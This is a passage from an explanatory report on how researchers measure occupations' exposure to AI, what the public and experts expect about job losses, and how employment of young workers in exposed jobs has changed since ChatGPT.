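Data on what people do with AI provide a better test. Across four reports on the use of Claude, Anthropic found that 97 percent of the tasks it observed had a β rating of 0.5 or 1, compared with about 55 percent of O*NET tasks. Tasks rated 1 made up 68 percent of the use, although only about one O*NET task in seven has that rating. The 2023 raters were good at identifying the kind of work that people would bring to a chatbot.

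The β ratings were much worse at predicting which feasible tasks people would use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues paired feasible tasks that appear in Anthropic's measure of use with feasible tasks that do not. The task in use had the higher β rating in only 54 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings, the figure was 64 to 67 percent. The 54 percent result is consistent with the 68 percent figure if a fairly small number of tasks, such as writing code, account for most of the traffic.

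People also use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do in theory. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical coverage at 94 percent of tasks and observed coverage at 33 percent. In office and administrative work, theoretical coverage was 90 percent. The 94 percent figure accounts for how long tasks take and how many people work in each occupation, and is a different measure from the average β score of 0.74 for these computer and mathematical occupations.

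Some of the gap comes from legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the work. Authorizing drug refills has a β rating of 1, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Some also comes from people using other AI products. Lawyers may use a specialized legal service and programmers may use a competitor's model, so the 33 percent is a low estimate of how much people use AI.

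### How observed exposure works

Anthropic turned the usage data into an index called observed exposure, in three steps:

1. Give a task 0 unless the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of it and its β rating is at least 0.5.
2. Give every other task 0.5, plus half of the share of its use that is automated. A task for which Claude only assists people gets 0.5, and one that it does entirely on its own gets 1.
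3. Average the tasks, weighted by the time that workers spend on each.

The data are from August and November 2025, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of exposure models. In the earlier example of a ten-task occupation, seven tasks are feasible. Suppose all ten tasks take the same time, and people use Claude for three of the feasible ones, fully automating two and getting only assistance with the third. Observed exposure is then (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, less than half the β score of 0.55.

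Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. BLS projections for 2024 to 2034 correlate slightly better with observed exposure than with β. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower, while β has no such relationship with the projections.

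The first step makes the index partly circular. A task with a β rating of 0 scores 0 however often people use Claude for it, so observed exposure cannot reveal tasks that the 2023 raters wrongly rated 0. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) does not accept such a hybrid score as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. The objection does not apply to the 97 percent figure, because Anthropic calculated it from usage before applying the filter.

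### Microsoft's score from Copilot conversations

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this problem in *Working with AI* (2025) by leaving β out of their index. The Chicago study used their index to separate high-use from low-use occupations. It draws on 100,000 randomly chosen US conversations with the free version of the Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024, and another 100,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down.

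A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's list of 332 work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to repair a sink, the user is trying to do repair work, while the AI is explaining. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. Matching them separately distinguishes work that AI assists with from work it performs itself.

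For each occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues then added up

completion rate × scope × importance

over all the activities that made up at least 0.05 percent of use. Completion rate is how often the AI finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share of conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is the activity's weight in the job. An activity with a weight of 0.3, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.12 to the score, while an activity below the 0.05 percent line adds nothing. They did this separately for user goals and AI actions and averaged the two results.

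The highest-scoring occupations include interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians, and sales and customer service representatives. Among broader groups, media and communication workers score 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, construction trades 0.07, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. These scores are useful mainly for comparing jobs, because a different cutoff for use would change them all.

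The Copilot score and β have a correlation of 0.73, weighted by employment. This supports the β ranking more strongly than observed exposure can, because Tomlinson and colleagues did not filter their data by β. The Copilot score's correlation with pay was only 0.13, so the idea that AI mainly concerns well-paid professionals may partly result from how researchers measured exposure. However, the people using a free chatbot in 2024 were not a sample of workers, and AI has improved greatly since. Scores also rose during the nine months of data, mainly because people tried Copilot for a wider range of activities. BLS has since begun to use the Copilot scores in its own AI exposure categories.

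Even with a correlation of 0.73, indices can disagree widely about single jobs. Water treatment plant operators are at the top of Webb's patent index, but Copilot's score for plant and system operators is 0.04, near the bottom. Legal support workers, an official category that includes paralegals, score 0.06 on Copilot's scale, the same as construction helpers. But Mouchel and colleagues' index gives paralegals 0.86, among its highest scores.

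### What happens when the rater changes

Most recent indices depend on a language model's ratings, and the choice of model matters a good deal. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports that Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found closer agreement when three models used its own rubric, with correlations of about 0.97 between their occupation scores. Clear instructions may therefore remove much of the disagreement.

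Schaal found correlations of 0.60 to 0.81 between three models' exposure ratings. Much of the disagreement came from the smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated almost every occupation with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, including pharmacy, library and forest technicians. Pharmacy technicians ranked among the five most exposed occupations in the combined index, a result Schaal treats as a probable error.

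The most thorough test is a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), which had nine language models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. It weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their job. The models' rankings were mostly similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent under one model to 38 percent under another.

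Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The share of jobs above 0.5 varies more because many jobs score just below 0.5, and a slightly more generous rater moves many of them above it. The cutoff of 0.7 made the estimates of the 2010s sensitive in the same way. The share also depends on how a speed-up is defined. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half of the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, while the order of the jobs hardly changed.

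Asking the same model again changed the ranking little. Switching to a different version from the same company could change it as much as switching companies. Averaging several models removes much of this variation, but not any error they all share. Language models are trained on text that includes a lot of writing about which jobs AI will affect, so nine models could agree because they reproduce the same popular beliefs from that text. Henseke and colleagues point out that comparing models with each other cannot detect this.

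They therefore compared their index with workers' reports of whether they use AI at work. If we pick one worker who says they do and one who says they don't, the index ranks the first worker's job as more exposed about 72 percent of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but the same beliefs could also affect whether workers think of the software they use as AI.

Henseke and colleagues then ran two studies of the labor market nine times each, once with each model's ratings. In all nine versions of the first, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, but the trend had begun before ChatGPT. The second examined online job advertisements, allowing for how easily each job can be done from home. It found a significant increase in advertisements for more exposed work after 2022 with seven models' ratings and a small decrease with the other two,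 so a researcher using only one model could have reported either result. Averaged over all nine, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

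## 2023 to 2026: what the public expected after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT, writers and programmers rose to the top of the AI exposure indices. Two Pew surveys from 2024 show which jobs the American public and AI experts expected AI to harm. McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 adults from August 12 to 18 and 1,013 experts from August 14 to October 31. They asked both groups whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs in the US, fewer jobs, or not much difference.

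| Group | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Not much difference | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 64% | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| AI experts | 39% | 19% | 33% | 10% |

The public was much gloomier, but the number of jobs in 2044 will not show who was right, because the question was about AI's effect on the number of jobs. If the US has 10 million more jobs by then, someone who answered "fewer" could still argue that there would have been 20 million more without AI.

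### Ten occupations

Pew also asked about ten occupations. It asked each half of the sample about five of them, so about 2,700 adults and 500 experts judged each one. The last column of the table comes from *AI exposure across work*, a personal website by Singulariki. The site averages Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings with Felten and colleagues' index and ranks 950 occupations, with the most exposed at the 100th percentile.

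| Occupation | Adults: fewer jobs | Adults: more jobs | Experts: fewer jobs | Experts: more jobs | Exposure percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 2% | 73% | 3% | 53 |
| Factory workers | 67% | 4% | 60% | 9% | Near the bottom (assemblers) |
| Journalists | 59% | 5% | 60% | 6% | 100 |
| Software engineers | 48% | 24% | 50% | 27% | 91 |
| Musicians | 45% | 5% | 35% | 9% | – |
| Teachers | 43% | 5% | 31% | 12% | 59 (elementary school) |
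| Truck drivers | 33% | 5% | 62% | 6% | 29 |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 12% | 27% | 27% | – |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 7% | 18% | 13% | – |
| Lawyers | 23% | 10% | 38% | 13% | – |

The public and the experts ranked most of these jobs similarly. The rank correlation between the shares of each group expecting fewer jobs is 0.67, or 0.83 without truck drivers. On average across the ten occupations, 45 percent of each group expected fewer jobs. So greater public pessimism about these ten occupations doesn't explain the 25-point gap on the question about all jobs. The experts may have expected AI to create jobs elsewhere, or many adults may have answered the broad question based on a general mood. Either is possible because Pew's ten occupations are not a representative sample of the economy.

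Truck drivers are the big exception, with experts more likely than adults to expect fewer jobs. Part of the gap comes from adults who were not sure (21 percent, against 5 percent of experts), but among people who gave an opinion, 65 percent of experts and 42 percent of adults expected fewer jobs. Experts also thought better of self-driving vehicles. In the same survey, 51 percent of them said that AI could already drive someone from one place to another better than a professional driver, compared with 19 percent of adults.

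That doesn't fully explain the public's answer, though. The share of adults who thought AI could write a news story better than a professional was also 19 percent, yet 59 percent expected fewer journalists. People were evidently considering more than the quality of AI's work. They may have expected publishers to accept cheaper, worse stories, or noticed that newspapers had been cutting staff for years.

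Both groups' forecasts about truck drivers run to 2044, so it is too early to tell which is more accurate. But specialists had been expecting automation to hurt truck drivers since at least 2013, and employment in the job then grew more than officially projected.

### Where the indices differ from both groups

Journalists and software engineers rank high on the exposure index, and about half or more of both the public and the experts expected job losses in these occupations. For truck drivers, the index is closer to the public's view than to the experts'. Most of both groups expected job losses among cashiers and factory workers, but cashiers rank near the middle of the index and assemblers near the bottom.

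The index and Pew's respondents could both be right, because the index mostly concerns software, whereas Pew asked about "artificial intelligence" without defining it. A respondent could reasonably have been thinking of factory robots or a shop with no checkout.

Anthropic's measure of actual AI use gives a similar picture for the few jobs on Pew's list that it describes, with computer programmers at the top. Anthropic describes teachers as less exposed, because AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom, and says AI cannot represent clients in court. The experts' views seem a little closer to the usage data for teachers, and the public's a little closer for lawyers, though lawyers also do a lot of reading and drafting.

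Five of Pew's occupations have their own percentile in the table. Across those five, the rank correlation with the index is 0.4 for the public and −0.5 for the experts, but five occupations are too few to show whose ranking fits the index better. Adding just factory workers, at the bottom of the index, changes the public's correlation to about −0.1.

### A worry and a forecast

Pew repeated its question about total jobs in a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Of those, 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The rise is well outside the new survey's margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

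| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 changed their views the most. They had been less likely than people in their thirties, forties and fifties to expect job losses, and are now about as likely.

Another 2026 poll, Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*, asked about a nearer date. Of the 1,000 people surveyed in May, 68 percent agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses for American workers within ten years, and 11 percent disagreed. Nobody could score this forecast without first deciding how many losses count as "widespread". It also differs from Pew's forecast, because AI could eliminate millions of jobs while creating as many others, in which case Verasight's majority would be right and Pew's wrong.

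The most quoted figure of 2025 measured concern rather than what people expected to happen. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 71 percent of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Ipsos polled 4,446 adults for Reuters from August 13 to 18, 2025. In the Reuters story on the poll, Lange and Alper noted that there were few signs of mass unemployment, with the jobless rate at 4.2 percent in July. That doesn't make the respondents wrong, because someone who gives permanent mass unemployment a one in ten chance has good reason to be concerned about it.

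Pew's 2024 surveys asked about both concern and expectations. Eighty-six percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI leading to job loss, while 64 percent expected fewer jobs, so at least 22 percent were concerned without expecting the number of jobs to fall. Among AI experts, 60 percent were at least somewhat concerned and 39 percent expected fewer jobs, a gap of at least 21 percent. Treating concern as expectation will therefore overstate how many people in either group predict job losses.

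Concern about AI and expectations of job loss can also change separately. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose only from 51 to 52 percent, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 56 to 47 percent, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly. This is some evidence that answers to the jobs question reflect more than a general mood. Among adults under 30, however, both shares rose steeply.

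### Workers' sense of their own risk

A person who expects AI to cut jobs in general may still feel safe at work. *What is Work For?* (2026) measured the two beliefs separately. One set of questions covered the respondent's own job and industry, including how likely AI was to replace or greatly change the job within ten years. The other covered AI's effect on jobs, the economy and politics in the country as a whole. In Denmark, and especially in India, people who used AI at work saw more risk to their own job and less to society. The reported differences were 0.28 standard deviations upward on the personal measure and 0.17 downward on the social one, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 61st percentile of personal worry and the 43rd of social worry. The study reports the opposite pattern elsewhere.

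Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that Claude users in more exposed occupations were more likely to think AI was replacing them or soon would. Users answered open questions about their hopes and fears for AI, and Claude inferred from their answers what each person's occupation was and whether they saw such a threat. For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the share of people who saw the threat was 1.3 points higher. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned it three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter, and people early in their careers mentioned it much more often than senior workers.

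The link is real but small. By that slope, computer programmers, at 75 percent observed exposure, would mention the threat only about 10 percentage points more often than workers whose jobs have none. The study also has an advantage in finding a link, because the exposure measure and the respondents both come from Claude. A cook who answers a survey of Claude users, for example, is not a typical cook. Nobody asked respondents directly whether they expected to lose their jobs, so those who did not mention it may still have been worried.

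In the same data, people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about job loss than those who had seen a modest speedup. But people whom AI had slowed down were also worried, including artists and writers who found the tools too rigid for their work but still expected AI-generated work to flood the market.

### Employers and an official index

Employers' plans matter more for employment than workers' fears. HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum finding that 41 percent of employers planned to reduce their workforce where AI could replicate people's work. The figure is hard to use because an employer could agree with that statement and still believe that AI can replicate very little of its work.

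A German experiment measured employers' beliefs more precisely, though in only one trade. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, e-mailed the tax advisors on Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025 and received 1,736 usable responses. They asked what percentage of the core tasks in four tax occupations machines could already do. They then randomly assigned respondents to a control group, which saw only its own estimates, or to one of three groups that also saw official scores for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. Everyone then gave new estimates and answered questions about hiring, pay and profits.

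The scores came from the Job-Futuromat, an index run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Its formula is simple:

automatability = automatable core tasks ÷ all core tasks × 100.

Each core task counts equally, and a task is automatable if a computer or a computer-controlled machine could do it entirely with current technology.

| Occupation | Official score | Respondents whose first estimate was lower | Average rise after seeing all four scores |
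|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Employers ranked the occupations much as the index did, with clerks the most automatable and assistants next, but nearly all of them gave lower numbers. Brüll and colleagues call this systematic underestimation. The comparison is skewed for clerks, because employers could not guess above 100 percent and even a guess of 95 percent would count as an underestimate. Auditors are a better test, and almost nine in ten employers guessed below the index for them as well.

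It is unclear whether the index or the employers are right. The employers see the clerks' work every day, including the parts that no task list mentions, but many had little experience with the newest tools. In firms with up to three employees, more than two thirds of respondents said they never used generative AI.

The scores changed employers' beliefs but not their plans to hire or dismiss staff. Brüll and colleagues also matched respondents to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies those employers posted. Employers who raised their estimates expected higher revenue and profits, hardly any extra wage growth, and more spending on training. German tax firms charge fees from a fixed schedule, so Brüll and colleagues argue that the gains would come from clerks serving more clients. Clerks had also been hard to recruit for years. For both reasons,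 an employer could believe that software can do nearly all of a clerk's tasks and still want to keep every clerk.

### What might explain the public's answers

Researchers have tested some of the usual explanations for how people judge these risks. Others are still guesses.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of losing a job rises with the hours a worker spends using AI each week. This fear is concentrated among people who use AI for the core of their occupation, such as programming, and is less common among those who use it for side tasks, such as drafting text. They think workers learn by using AI what it can replace, and become afraid well before any job losses. They found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations.

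However, the people who rely on AI most are not always the most afraid. In the first results of a survey of Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that those who delegated the most work to AI were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, even though more than a third of all respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Willingness to delegate differs from hours of use, and confident people may delegate more. Neither study assigned people to use AI, so neither can show that using it changed their minds.

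Much of the public's pessimism in 2024 also can't have come from direct experience with chatbots. In Pew's survey, 72 percent of adults had heard of AI chatbots and 47 percent of those had used one, or about a third of all adults. Since 64 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, at least 30 percent of adults expected this without having used a chatbot.

The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent the following summer, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Alarming news coverage is the most obvious explanation, though conversations with friends and first encounters with ChatGPT fit the timing equally well. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to record what people read, or vary it at random.

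There is better evidence that people tend to expect automation to spare their own jobs, as Pew had already found in 2015 and 2017. Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how automatable their own occupation was by the same German index, and changed their training plans when they learned its score. The tax study may show the same tendency. Its respondents were nearly all tax advisors, and after seeing the official scores they changed their estimates for clerks more than those for their own profession. But the official score for clerks was also much higher, which could explain the difference.

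The public was right to pick cashiers, factory workers and journalists, which suggests that people look for automation they have already seen or trades they know are shrinking. Self-checkout machines and robot arms are familiar, and journalism had been losing jobs for years. This is conjecture, but it would explain why people with no knowledge of AI research can rank jobs in nearly the same order as experts. It would also make people slow to notice a threat to an occupation that is still growing. Software engineering is a partial counterexample, because a small majority of adults already expected machines to take it over in 2017, when employers were hiring many software engineers.

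The public's sense of timing is much less credible. Verasight asked about the next ten years and Pew about the next 20, yet nearly the same share of respondents predicted losses, 68 and 71 percent. If people were thinking about pace, many more should have predicted losses over the longer period. The two polls used different wording, so this is only weak evidence that respondents decide whether AI will take jobs and pay little attention to the date in the question. A pollster could test this by giving each deadline to a random half of one sample. Walsh's non-experts did name years in 2017, and researchers have since asked a public sample for numerical forecasts, which are easier to check against what happened than a majority's expectation of "fewer jobs".

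## Employment since ChatGPT, by exposure and age

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, US employment has grown even in the occupations that rank highest on the exposure indices. But employment among the youngest workers in those occupations has fallen well behind, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

The most detailed figures come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks a fixed set of firms that use ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. Its August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by the β score based on GPT-4's ratings. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after November 2022. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent, so high β scores did not correspond to shrinking employment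 in that fifth as a whole.

### A shortfall of 19 percent

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no such gap, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10 percent.

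Earlier editions of the paper gave 13 percent and then 16 percent. Those figures came from a regression that removed changes affecting all of a firm's workers, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 percent, which comes from the simpler division above. By that simpler method, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the regression results have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data.

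### What the figure counts

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs or are out of work. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 there were 51 in the exposed jobs and 47 in the others, 98 in all. If both groups had grown by 10 percent, there would have been 110, so the shortfall is 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1 percent of all jobs in it, which is easy to miss in figures for all ages.

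The calculation also double-counts people who switch fields. If young people would have held 100 exposed jobs and 100 other jobs, but ten of them take other jobs instead of exposed ones, the totals become 90 and 110. The same division then gives a shortfall of 18 percent, even though nobody is out of work. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because total employment in this age group fell about 2 percent while employment in every older group grew.

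Employers reduced these jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also quit or were dismissed less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The fall in hiring would count as displacement if AI caused it, but payroll records do not show why employers hired less. Base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

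The sample covers only full-time workers at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It has few firms with under ten employees, underrepresents retail and restaurant work, and overrepresents exposed occupations. The results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but young people could still have moved to small new companies that don't use ADP.

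### Age and education

The next table compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed, using firms with records since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Gap in growth, in percentage points | Gap after adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
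| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for ages 22 to 25 are statistically significant, and the adjusted figure for that group is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. At firms with records only since 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

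It is unclear which column is right. If graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is better. But graduates' jobs also rely on the kind of written, teachable knowledge that language models handle well, so adjusting for degrees would remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also found that among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed ones, so the decline is not confined to graduates' jobs.

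### Whether AI replaces or assists

Workers in two equally exposed occupations can use AI very differently. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those where the AI does a task and those where it helps a person do it. For each age group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran one regression that included how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how much of that use automates the work, and how much assists the worker.

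Young workers' employment was clearly related to automation, but not to assistance or to the amount of use by itself. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percent less employment growth among people aged 22 to 25, and about 4 percent less among people aged 26 to 30. For workers over 40, the difference was under 1 percent. Assistance had a small positive relationship with employment for workers over 40, about 2 percent per standard deviation for those aged 41 to 49.

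This is the paper's strongest evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump in office hiring to follow how people use a chatbot. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs also fell most in the states with the heaviest use of Claude, by about 19 percent, but these states may differ in other ways. The data on automation date from 2025 and 2026, when much of the decline had already happened, and Claude itself classified which conversations were automation.

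### What national data show

In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference that chance could explain. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points.

The ADP data and the survey disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, where the more exposed jobs grew 7 points slower in the ADP data but 25 points faster in the survey. Recent changes to the survey's population weights explain some of this difference. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The decline in these white-collar industries therefore looks real, but the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

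In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) analyzed more recent figures from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They compared January to October 2022 with July 2025 to September 2026, and counted an occupation as exposed if its GPT-4 exposure rating was in the top fifth.

| Age | Employment in exposed jobs | Employment in other jobs |
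|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | No change | +8% |
| 30–49 | +9% | +4% |

Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell about 7 percent relative to their employment in other jobs, although the number in exposed jobs did not fall. The same ratio rose about 5 percent for the older group, so the young group's decline relative to the older group was about 12 percent. Almost all of this decline appeared after June 2025. The survey is too small to reliably detect a relative decline of less than about 11 percent in the earlier period, so the lack of a detectable decline then is weak evidence that there was none.

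The CPS result also depends heavily on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, it shrank to 2 percent, which chance could explain. In government records of employment by industry, they found a relative decline of about 16 percent by the end of 2025, which was robust to different weightings. But those records do not list occupations, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed along with the programmers.

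### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Anthropic used CPS data to compare unemployment rates among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 percent with none. The gap between the two groups had increased only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the increase was not statistically significant.

A test like this can miss modest effects. The researchers estimated that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment rate relative to the other group. For a quarter of the US labor force of about 170 million, one point is roughly 400,000 people. The test would detect a doubling of exposed workers' unemployment rate from 3 to 6 percent, a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, so it is good evidence that nothing on that scale has happened.

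Unemployment is also a poor measure of how people seeking their first job are faring, because they may have no previous occupation to report or may stay in school. The researchers therefore followed people aged 22 to 25 from month to month and counted how many started new jobs. About 2 percent a month started a job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate held steady. The rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower after ChatGPT than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no similar drop among workers over 25. The result fits the ADP finding that employers hired fewer young people, but would be weak evidence by itself.

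Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found much the same age pattern in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis. They linked exposure to employment declines only among younger workers, and inferred a slight effect on total unemployment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) reported more broadly that workers in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption had larger falls than others in their rates of finding and switching jobs.

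If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the affected occupations should drop unusually fast. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI came into wide use. It also found no visible relationship between exposure and employment or unemployment. In the June 2026 update, the mix was still changing at a normal pace and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (2025) reached a similar result, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as evidence that exposed jobs have not seen widespread declines.

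These findings do not contradict the ADP data. If an employer stops hiring 23-year-old programmers and keeps the 40-year-olds, the occupational mix barely moves.

### Denmark, France and Canada

Most US studies compare occupations by exposure to AI and lack data on which employers use it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to government records of pay and employment. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no decline in early-career employment that they could tie to adopting AI, according to Meng and Chen. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of the study found nearly universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, and still no measurable effect on earnings.

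The Danish results are a serious problem for the view that AI caused the decline, because if it did, employers who use AI should be the first to hire fewer young people. The results are less decisive if employers also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, since firms that hardly use it yet could do the same. The evidence from individual US firms is mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms advertising for staff to bring in generative AI slowed their junior hiring from 2023, relative to other firms. But Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Copilot tended to hire more entry-level software engineers. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that is already reorganizing may adopt it and change its junior hiring at the same time.

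Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Meng and Chen describe French evidence that young people's permanent contracts in these occupations also ended less often. This resembles the US pattern of less hiring and fewer exits.

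Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). A decline in both groups of jobs weakens the case that AI caused the decline in the exposed ones.

### The slowdown before ChatGPT

The main argument against AI as the cause is that conditions for workers in exposed jobs were already worsening before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming unemployment insurance. This risk is usually much lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap began to narrow in early 2022. After ChatGPT's launch, when an effect of AI should have been growing, the risk leveled off or fell in most exposed groups.

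Frank and colleagues also found that the gap closed as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, starting in March 2022. When they ignored interest rates, exposure seemed to raise unemployment risk substantially after ChatGPT's launch. Once they allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates, adding exposure after the launch explained less than 0.1 percent more of the variation. This doesn't prove that interest rates were responsible, because almost anything that started to affect exposed jobs in 2022 would have risen along with interest rates.

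Unemployment claims also miss many new graduates, the group at the center of the dispute, because they have never held a job that would entitle them to benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT's release, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also taking fewer of the best-paid jobs, which suggests that the market had weakened for graduates in general. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that language models can do found their first jobs slightly sooner. This is only a correlation, since students choose their own courses, but it fits poorly with the idea that AI had made those skills worthless.

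Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found the same timing in job advertisements, which peaked in March and April 2022 for the most exposed fifth of occupations and then fell sharply. The two are economists at Google, which sells AI. They also doubt that employers could have replaced young staff with AI so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the employment decline in the original ADP paper had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT for large companies, with promises about privacy and security, until that August.

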